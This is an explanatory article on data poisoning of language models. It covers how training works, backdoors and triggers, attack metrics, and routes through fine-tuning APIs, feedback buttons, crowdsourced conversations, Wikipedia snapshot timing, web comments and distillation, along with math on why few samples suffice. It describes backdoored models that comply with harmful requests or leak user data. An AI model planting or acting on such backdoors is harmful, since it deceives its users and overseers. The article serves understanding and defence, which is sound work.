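# Data poisoning of language models through APIs: how small changes in training data alter accuracy and bias

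## How language models learn from data and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are exposed to it because their developers need enormous quantities of text, and outsiders write most of that text. The attacker does not need to break into anyone's computers. The finished model may do well on every ordinary test but give the attacker's chosen answers on one subject or after one phrase.

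### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

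Training compares such predictions with real text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which at any one position comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the training text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions) would alter that average. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many such steps make the continuations that occur in the training text more probable and the others less probable.

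The formula has no term for who wrote the text or whether it is true. Training on a passage in which "that" comes next raises the probability of "that", whether a novelist or an attacker wrote the passage. A model can also pick up bias this way without an attacker. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences in which a professor is "he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

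### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Each training example is a passage of text, such as a web page containing the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2". Nobody has to label it, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it and the text already contains the correct answer. A page of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 999 predictions to score. The resulting model continues text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

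Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each of which typically pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. For example, the prompt might be an instruction to translate "When does the flight arrive?" into Chinese, and the response would be the Chinese sentence. The loss is the same as before, but developers often compute it only on the response tokens. A fine-tuning API is a service that accepts a customer's examples over the network, commonly as a file of such pairs, and returns access to a model trained on them. To save memory, many developers freeze the original weights and train only a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. At rank 8, the adapter for a matrix of 16.8 million numbers has about 65,000 trainable numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large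 Language Models*, count both adapter training and full retraining as fine-tuning, because both change the parameters that produce the model's behaviour.

In preference training, each example consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label showing which response is better. In the textbook's example, the prompt asks how to embezzle money; the preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected one begins to explain fake expense reports. Developers can use these judgments in several ways, one of which is the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earned high predicted rewards. A dishonest judgment can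 therefore influence the model even if the person who gave it wrote none of the text.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An example is often a fine-tuning pair whose response was written by the teacher. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities may also use the whole distribution as the target. In the toy case, the student learns to reproduce all four probabilities, and the loss becomes −Σ q ln p, where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A student that gives each of the four words 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. One that matches the teacher exactly reaches 1.21, the lowest value possible here. The student therefore learns the teacher's second and third choices along with its first, and the loss does not distinguish the teacher's skills from its faults.

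### What counts as poisoning

Researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that some reserve the word for tampering with training data, while others also apply it to attackers who control the training procedure itself and give the victim a corrupted model. The review calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. A person who can only submit examples is limited to data poisoning. Fine-tuning APIs are slightly harder to classify. NIST lists them among the ways of gaining control over a model's parameters, which is fair, since the customer decides what the model will be trained on. But the customer supplies only examples, so the mechanism is still data poisoning.

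Poisoning also requires an attacker who intends to change the model's behavior. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could weaken a model's safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests. The outcome may resemble that of an attack, but it is an accident of fine-tuning if nobody intended it.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform worse on everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, since the loss of quality shows up in standard performance measures. Other attackers want the model to repeat one false claim or show one slant, such as a wrong date for a treaty or a consistently flattering account of a politician. A general test may contain no questions on that subject, in which case the model's score barely changes.

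A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger will see the model behave normally. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes one trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and another that makes it produce gibberish.

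Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. Later ones, according to Fendley and colleagues, used a sentence's syntax, its style or a concept mentioned in it. Such triggers make the distinction between a backdoor and a slant less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used names such as "James Bond" and "Joe Biden" as triggers, and one could equally say that their poisoned models had acquired a slant about those people. The practical difference is that an attacker who chooses a rare string must get it into somebody's prompt, whereas users who have never heard of the attack will type a famous name themselves.

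Poisoned examples don't have to contain errors. Wan and colleagues distinguish dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker may attach a wrong answer to an example, from clean-label attacks, in which every answer is correct. For example, a favourable review labelled "positive" is accurate, so a human checker would have no reason to remove it. But if enough favourable reviews mention the same name, a model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of approval.

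### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of relevant test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For N prompts that contain the trigger, Fendley and colleagues write it as an average:

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ F(response)

F is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or a value in between when the behaviour comes in degrees, such as how insulting an answer is. The researcher has to choose F, and the results depend heavily on that choice. An unpoisoned model also makes mistakes, so a success rate means little without the same measurement on a clean model. For this reason, Wan and colleagues ran both kinds of model on the same prompts.

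The measured success rate of a poisoning attack also depends on how many responses count as one trial. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports success both for a single response and as "pass@32", which by the usual convention counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 responses shows the behaviour. A behaviour that appears in 2% of single responses would appear at least once in 32 independent responses about 48% of the time. The rate also depends on when in training it is measured. In one run of a model with 4 billion weights, poisoned during pretraining, the pass@32 rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 24.2% after preference training, so a researcher who tested only after pretraining would have missed the backdoor.

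Accuracy on clean inputs measures how well the poisoned model does on ordinary prompts without the trigger. An attacker usually wants this accuracy to stay the same. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" more narrowly in their experiment with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. There, it measures how often the model stays in English when the prompt lacks the trigger. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still have become worse at arithmetic. They also measure "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model stays in English when the prompt contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger, to test how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

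They measure gibberish by its perplexity instead of a success rate. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. They count an attack as successful if perplexity increases by more than 50 after the trigger.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but 0.01% of a set of a million, so the rate and the absolute number can give very different impressions of the same attack. Pretraining researchers often count tokens instead of documents because documents vary so much in length. Converting between the two rates requires the average lengths of the poisoned documents and of all documents.

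### Prompt injection and retrieval

Press reports sometimes confuse data poisoning with two other attacks that also use deceptive text. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes while answering, such as an email it has to summarise. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The other attack targets retrieval, in which a system searches the web or a document store at answer time and gives the results to the model. An attacker can corrupt the answer by planting a false page where the search will find it.

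Neither an injected instruction nor a planted web page changes the model's weights. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt alters only the context and the temporary activity inside the network, and Li and colleagues leave both attacks out of their survey for that reason. Removing the deceptive text from the context and asking again helps distinguish these attacks from training data poisoning. An injected instruction or planted page normally stops affecting the answers once it is removed, but poisoned training data still affects the model for every user, even if the original examples are deleted from the training set after the model has learned from them. The same web page can do both kinds of harm, first when a search retrieves it and later when a developer collects it for pretraining.

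### From spam filters to instruction-tuned models

Data poisoning is older than today's language models. In 2004 many email programs used Bayesian spam filters, which learn from the user's own mail to estimate how likely a message is to be spam, given the words in it. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he had presented at a 2004 conference at MIT. Both added extra words to spam to get it past a filter, which most researchers would now call evasion because the filter's training data stayed intact. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, did poison the training data. They added common English words to the spam that a filter was trained and tested on, so that it began to treat everyday words as signs of spam. The filter still caught nearly all spam, but the share of messages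 it marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. NIST overlooks this experiment when it dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the mailing list of the SpamBayes filter, reported a newer finding that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make that filter useless, and noted how similar it was to the 2004 work. The first backdoor, BadNets, followed in 2017. A small patch added to some training images taught a classifier to mislabel any image that carried the patch. In 2023 Wan and colleagues applied the method to instruction-tuned language models, which are fine-tuned to follow written instructions across many tasks. They placed poisoned examples in five of ten training datasets and tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using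 negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights misclassified nearly all of these texts as positive, while their accuracy on regular inputs did not change.

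## How outsiders' data reaches training through APIs

Outsiders rarely have direct access to a developer's training program. They send text or judgments through an interface, and someone later trains a model on that data. The relevant parts of a training example are the prompt, the response and the label that grades the response. Each route lets an outsider write a different combination of these parts. The routes also affect different models, whose users bear most of the harm.

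In the table, "developer" means whoever trains the model, which could be a large AI company or a small firm adapting another company's model.

| Route | What the outsider controls | What the provider or developer controls | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning API | Prompts, responses and some settings; in some services, the scoring | Base model, training program, checks on the upload | Users of that one model, and anyone its owner uses it against |
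| Feedback buttons | Prompt and label | Response; which votes enter training | Users of the next version |
| Retained conversations | Prompt | Response; choice of conversations | Users of the next version; other contributors |
| Submitted transcripts | Prompt and response | Choice of transcripts | Users of the resulting model; other contributors |
| Encyclopedias and comment sections | A passage on a page | Crawling, text extraction, filtering | Users of every model trained on the corpus |
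| Code hosts and dataset hubs | Whole files or datasets, labels included | Whether to download them, and what to keep | Users of every model trained on them |
| Outputs of another model | Responses, if the outsider runs the teacher | Prompts; choice of outputs | Users of the student |

### Fine-tuning APIs

A fine-tuning API gives an outsider the most control over the training examples. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and starts the job. The customer can also set the number of passes over the file, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. Google controls the base model and the training program. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. In a file of that size, one example makes up 0.2% to 1% of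 the data.

Some services accept a grader in place of written responses. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes Amazon's version, in which the customer supplies prompts and a reward function (code or a second model that scores each answer). The model being trained writes the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A fault can therefore enter through the scoring as well as the text.

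Fine-tuning creates a new model in the customer's own account and leaves the base model unchanged, so a customer who uploads poisoned examples does not affect anyone else's model. The customer may want to remove the refusals that the provider trained into the model, which puts at risk the people they then use it against. They could also use the model to run a public chatbot, whose users would have no way of knowing that it had a hidden slant.

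An honest customer can upload poisoned data unknowingly. A company might build its training file from customer-service logs, paid contributors' work or a dataset it found online, and one dishonest contributor could poison a model that the company and its users trust. The provider receives the same kind of upload from honest and malicious customers, but an honest customer would welcome a warning.

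OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, so any backdoor in a tuned copy of these models will disappear from the standard API that day.

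Google still offers fine-tuning, but only on its cloud platform. Its separate service for developers lost its last tunable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on the cloud platform on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* also list "continuous tuning" for that model, which lets customers keep training a model they have already tuned. If the new examples come from users' conversations, each round gives a dishonest user another chance to poison the training data.

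Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers fine-tune Amazon's own Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). Its reinforcement fine-tuning also covers OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which are open-weight models (their developers have published the weights). In March 2026, SageMaker, Amazon's broader machine-learning service, added twelve more open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, five Qwen models and a small Llama (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). It offers preference training as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Customers can therefore still tune some OpenAI models at Amazon after OpenAI ends its own fine-tuning service. They can also download open weights and train them on their own machines, where no provider inspects the examples.

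### Feedback endpoints

Feedback buttons give an outsider much less freedom. In May 2023 the ChatGPT website let users give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment and tick boxes about its faults or merits. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) records that users who asked for a second response could say whether it was better than the first, worse or about the same. A "better" or "worse" rating has the same form as a preference-training example.

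The company decides whether a vote enters training and how much weight it gets. OpenAI has used at least some votes, combining feedback on non-factual ChatGPT answers with further labelled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. Dishonest votes submitted the same way could have the opposite effect and harm everyone who used the next version. Attackers are somewhat limited because they don't write the responses, but they can often get a model to write a particular sentence and then vote on it.

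Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 people about their use of ChatGPT and its feedback features. They concluded that the design encourages quick, individual ratings that go only from user to company, and discourages discussion among users. People outside the company can't see and dispute a dishonest rating the way any Wikipedia editor can undo a dishonest edit.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also collect ratings from their users. According to Google Cloud's release notes, a Feedback service that Google put into preview on 29 July 2026 collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people who use its customers' agents. Google presents the service as a way to analyse feedback and troubleshoot agents. The ratings would change a model only if the customer trained on them.

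### Conversations and transcripts

A conversation can become a training example even if nobody rates it, since it already consists of prompts and responses. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways of collecting conversations. In direct submission, contributors hand over finished transcripts or question-and-answer pairs, so a dishonest contributor can write both the prompts and the responses. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on conversations that people had shared through ShareGPT. In hosted interaction, the developer runs a chatbot and keeps eligible conversations for later training. The contributor writes only the prompts, and the hosted model writes every response. The provider's terms and, in many services, an account setting determine which conversations are eligible.

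Furukawa and Oprea tried to make a fine-tuned model reveal the training questions that other people had contributed, whereas most poisoning attacks try to change a model's answers. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 5,040 ordinary examples in mathematics or coding plus a small number of poisoned ones. The poisoned examples read like normal course material, but they taught the model that when it was asked for a question on some topic, it should give one from its training data. The researchers hoped the model would also reveal questions the attacker had never seen.

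After training, the simulated attacker collected an average of 100 outputs for each topic on a list and treated them as guesses at other people's questions. The attacker saw only the text of the outputs and did not know which base model the developer had used. On the mathematics dataset, OpenMathInstruct, a guess counted as near-verbatim if its similarity to a real training question exceeded 0.80. The similarity score is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and identical texts score 1.

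With Qwen2.5-14B and data from OpenMathInstruct, the attacker recovered 2.38% of other people's questions without poisoning and 8.84% with 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the training set. For 5,040 questions, that would be a rise from about 120 to about 445. On AceReason, a dataset of mathematics and coding problems, 50 poisoned examples raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.90% to 5.85%. The rate rose much less for other combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on OpenMathInstruct, even 100 poisoned examples raised it only from 2.31% to 2.77%.

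Furukawa and Oprea compared direct submission with hosted interaction using 100 poisoned examples. On OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-14B leaked 8.44% of the questions after direct submission and 3.49% after hosted interaction. Leakage after hosted interaction exceeded the unpoisoned baseline in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and leakage after direct submission was higher still in six of them. The direct attacker used questions from the same source as everyone else's, while the hosted attacker had to use questions that the chatbot made up, so the gap does not show how much it helps an attacker to write the response. Furukawa and Oprea think this mismatch may partly explain the result.

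They also computed the loss on prompts as well as responses, which trained the model directly to predict other people's questions. When they computed it on responses alone, as many developers do, fewer questions leaked, although poisoning still increased the leakage in most combinations. The 8.84% is a share of the training questions, not of the guesses. An attacker without the original data would find it hard to tell the real questions from ones the model made up.

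For comparison, the researchers tested model poisoning, in which a dishonest supplier puts a backdoor into the base model before the company fine-tunes it. The supplier devoted about 49% of its instruction data to the backdoor, yet the method recovered only 2.30% of the questions from Qwen2.5-14B, slightly less than after ordinary fine-tuning with no attack. A contributor of a hundred examples therefore did more damage than a supplier who controlled the base model. The victims were the other contributors and the company that had paid to assemble the dataset. Poisoning had little effect on the model's measured usefulness, so the company would have had no obvious reason to investigate.

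### Public platforms

Outsiders can add text to public platforms without dealing with the AI developer. They write to an encyclopedia, a comment section or a code host, sometimes using a program to post automatically, and a crawler later copies the page. An attacker usually cannot know which pages will end up in a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two ways to get around this uncertainty in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

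Large image datasets such as LAION-400M consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures to later downloaders. At 2022 prices, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on which of ten datasets the attacker chose, and $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. Researchers looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none. Six of the ten datasets later adopted the check they recommended, which compares each download with a digital fingerprint of the original. Text corpora are less exposed because archives such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can affect only later crawls.

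Wikipedia also distributes copies of its text twice a month. Its editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy preserves any vandalism present when the copying program reaches the article. Carlini and colleagues found that the program went through articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit the article shortly before it was copied, leaving editors little time to undo the change. For each article, the researchers estimated the chance that an edit would be made in time and survive until the article was copied. They averaged this chance over all articles and chose the timing that gave the best result. They concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

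The researchers based this figure on records of edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and made no malicious edits themselves. Assuming only one attempt per article makes the estimate cautious, but they left out rate limits and bans, which they expected would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order or delaying new edits, so the figure is best read as an estimate for 2022.

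The importance of this attack also depends on how much of a corpus comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later open corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who reached 6.5% of the articles would control about 0.1% of the Pile but only about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents. Models for other languages may be more exposed. Carlini and colleagues found the non-English Wikipedias more vulnerable to this attack, and multilingual datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

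Graf and colleagues also objected that earlier work had not followed poisoned text through the filters that developers apply before training. They did so for comments on ordinary web pages, splitting the chance that a poisoned comment reaches the final corpus into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

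Of 181,857 pages in a crawl from late 2025, 3.4% had comment sections. The researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of such pages. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments remained. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

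At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. Nearly all of those pages would have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need to post about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted the comment.

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, and they acknowledge that defences against bots could make the true figure lower than 0.13%. Reaching 0.13% would also require an attacker to post on every page that takes comments. Their comparison with Wikipedia's 0.067% needs care, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the corpus that remained after filtering. They tested only Dolma 3's filters, and other developers' filters may remove more or less. Advertisements did not work, because they load after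 the page itself and a crawler that saves the raw page captures only an empty slot.

Code hosts and dataset hubs let outsiders contribute whole files. A developer may download a dataset of thousands of examples and fine-tune on it without reading more than a few. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report published on 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that this kind of supply-chain attack can affect coding agents, which are models that write and run programs for a user. Poisoned post-training datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on somebody else's computer. A chatbot with the same fault could only display the harmful code, but an agent may have permission to run it.

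A security scan of the downloaded file may not detect the poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model need not contain any malicious program. The backdoor is spread across the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

### Outputs of other models

To train a student model by distillation, developers often collect a teacher model's outputs through an ordinary API. The student's developer writes the prompts and chooses which answers to keep, but anyone who has poisoned the teacher may still be able to affect the student's users. Reading the responses may miss the poisoning, because a student can pick up some traits from data that has no visible connection to them.

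Outside data can enter the same model at several stages. Five of the twelve models that AWS added to SageMaker in March 2026 are Llama or Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A company that fine-tunes one of them depends on pretraining data chosen by Meta or Alibaba, on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and on its own examples, but it can fully inspect only its own examples.

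Developers can also fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what earlier agents saw and did while using websites and software tools. *Silent Sabotage*, a paper listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, reports that an attacker who altered 5% of the traces could plant hidden behaviours, such as leaking a user's confidential information. Altering that many would be hard for an outsider if the developer collected traces from thousands of unrelated websites, but far easier if most of them came from a few sites or tools that the outsider could influence.

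## Why a few examples can change what a model has learned

Whichever route an attacker uses, their examples end up mixed with thousands or billions written by other people. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions can still matter because almost none of the others contain any evidence about the particular thing the attacker wants to change.

### The mix of continuations in one context

A context is the run of tokens that comes before a prediction. Suppose one context occurs n_c times in clean examples and n_p times in poisoned ones. Let p_c(z) be the share of the clean occurrences that continue with token z, p_p(z) the same share among the poisoned occurrences, and q(z) the model's probability for z. Each occurrence adds −ln q of its actual next token to the loss, so the average loss in this context is

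average loss = −Σ m(z) ln q(z)

m(z) = (n_c p_c(z) + n_p p_p(z)) / (n_c + n_p)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The quantity m is the mix of continuations that followed the context in training. The loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ m ln q = −Σ m ln m + Σ m ln(m/q)

The first part is the entropy of the mix, which depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities, q, are from the mix, m. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals m. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's prediction equals the mix, which includes the poisoned data.

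*LLM Biases* (2026) proves this result as a lemma, so it needs no experiment. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses the same split for a whole training set and works out when a linear model can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. The model cannot reach the minimum exactly, because with finite weights it always gives a little probability to tokens that never followed the context.

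Suppose that 250 of the 10 million documents in a corpus give the same false opening year for a museum, a poisoning rate of 0.0025%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every document about the museum states the year once, in the same words, and that the n_c clean documents about it all give the true year. The fitted probability of the false year is then 250 / (n_c + 250).

| Clean documents that state the year | Fitted probability of the false year |
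|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% |

The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. If the developer added 90 million documents about other subjects, the poisoning rate would fall to 0.00025%, but the false year would stay at 83%. Only more clean documents about the museum would lower that figure. If their number also grew from 50 to 500, the false year would fall to 33%.

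The formula predicts that an attacker can easily change how a model responds to rare triggers and obscure subjects, but will find it hard to change well-documented facts. If a trigger string never appears in the clean data, the model learns what follows it only from the attacker's examples. Even a famous name can appear in a rare context. Millions of web pages mention James Bond, but a fine-tuning set may contain very few examples that ask for the sentiment of a text about him.

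*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared how accurately models answered factual questions with how many pretraining documents mentioned the people or things involved. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in models of up to 176 billion weights, and the paper presents evidence that the relationship is causal. When a model has seen little clean evidence about a fact, it often has no firm correct answer that an attacker would need to displace.

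### How closely models follow the counts

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested frequency matching by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced this mix would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when only solutions of equal length were compared. Models with up to 3 billion weights also stayed within about a percentage point of 50%, so training had not favoured the correct solutions over the consistently wrong ones.

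When the errors were random, the correct solutions received a 59.0% share in the 86-million-weight model, so the random errors lost about nine points of their share. Errors that agreed with each other lost nothing, with one exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct answer received 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. An attacker's poisoned examples usually agree with each other, so they are more like the consistent errors than the random ones.

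As expected, the models shifted toward the rule that supplied more of the solutions. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models rated the false solution more probable than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. These results measure how often the models preferred the false solution, so they do not show that the models reproduced the 60% and 80% shares exactly.

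When two training documents contradict each other, one may influence a language model more than the other. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on equal numbers of texts in each style, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions. The newspaper-style version was more probable than the novel-style one in 63.9% of tests, and the correctly spelled version was more probable than the misspelled one in 59.5%. The newspaper-style version was more probable about as often when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not just matching styles.

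They propose that models learn which features are typical of text that agrees with the rest of the corpus, and give more weight to text with those features. To test this, they attributed claims to invented newspapers and varied how often each group of newspapers agreed with other documents. The fine-tuned model came to prefer the group that usually agreed with the majority, even for people on whom there was no majority view. The numbers n_c and n_p are therefore better read as weighted counts, with weights that nobody knows in advance.

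### Contexts share weights

The derivation assumes that the model can set its prediction for each context independently, but a real model can do this for at most a tiny fraction of the contexts in its training text. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k weights and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary predictions exactly for at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. For a model with 13 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 260,000 contexts. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion weights and were trained on 260 billion tokens, most of them in contexts that occurred only once, since long stretches of text seldom repeat word for word.

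Models have to use the same weights for many contexts, so what they learn in one affects their predictions in others. This often helps an attacker, who does not have to guess the user's exact wording. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave positive feedback to false statements that a model had produced in response to artificial prompts. After training on this feedback, the model repeated the falsehoods when the researchers asked about the subject directly.

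Sharing also makes it hard to measure how much clean evidence supports a fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts for which the text offered reasonable support, such as the capital of a country. They then trained a second model after removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly uncommon. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from lucky guesses or sentences the filter missed, but models can also infer answers from related facts. Clean text may therefore help protect a fact without stating it, and a count of direct statements would miss that protection.

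### How examples push the weights

The mixture formula describes the result of training until the loss reaches its minimum. Actual training takes a limited number of steps, so the result also depends on how much each example changes the model. In the museum example, suppose the model chooses only between the true year and the false one, and that a single adjustable number s sets the probability of the false year, q = 1/(1 + e^−s). A training step on a poisoned example raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − q, while a step on a clean example lowers it by an amount proportional to q.

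At the start, q is close to 0. Each poisoned example then pushes at almost full strength, while a clean one hardly pushes back, because the model already predicts it well. As q rises, the poisoned examples push less and the clean ones more. The two sides balance when

n_p (1 − q) = n_c q, which gives q = n_p / (n_c + n_p)

This is the mixture formula again, reached from the training steps instead of the minimum.

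In a full model, each example has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how its loss would change with each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, a step on example z changes the loss on the attacker's chosen output by

change in target loss ≈ −η (g_target · g_z)

where η is the learning rate, g_target and g_z are the two gradients, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes the attacker's output more probable. If they are at right angles, it has no effect.

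Poisoned examples are all designed to produce the same change in the model, so their gradients tend to point toward that change and their effects add up. Clean examples about cooking or tax law push in many other directions. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and 250 poisoned examples have an average cosine of 0.5 with the direction the attacker wants (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Their combined push in that direction is 250 × 0.5 = 125. If 10 million unrelated examples have cosines of about 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 0.01 × √10,000,000, or 32, toward or away from the attacker's direction, so they don't reliably reinforce the poison or cancel it.

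These cosines are invented for illustration, and the argument depends on their signs being random. If every unrelated example had a cosine of −0.01 with the target, the total would be −100,000, which would overwhelm the poison. Clean examples that use the trigger normally or state the true fact do push against the target. The effect of clean examples that merely resemble the poisoned ones is harder to predict, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which they strengthened the poison.

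*TraceGuard* (2026) makes the same argument for models trained on pairs of images and captions. In its first-order approximation, the contributions of poisoned pairs to the attacker's goal add up, while the effects of clean pairs spread over many concepts. Some attacks on image classifiers exploit the alignment. *SAGE* (2026) describes one, gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts the poisoned images until their gradient lines up with that of the attacker's goal. It reports that the attack works even on models trained from scratch.

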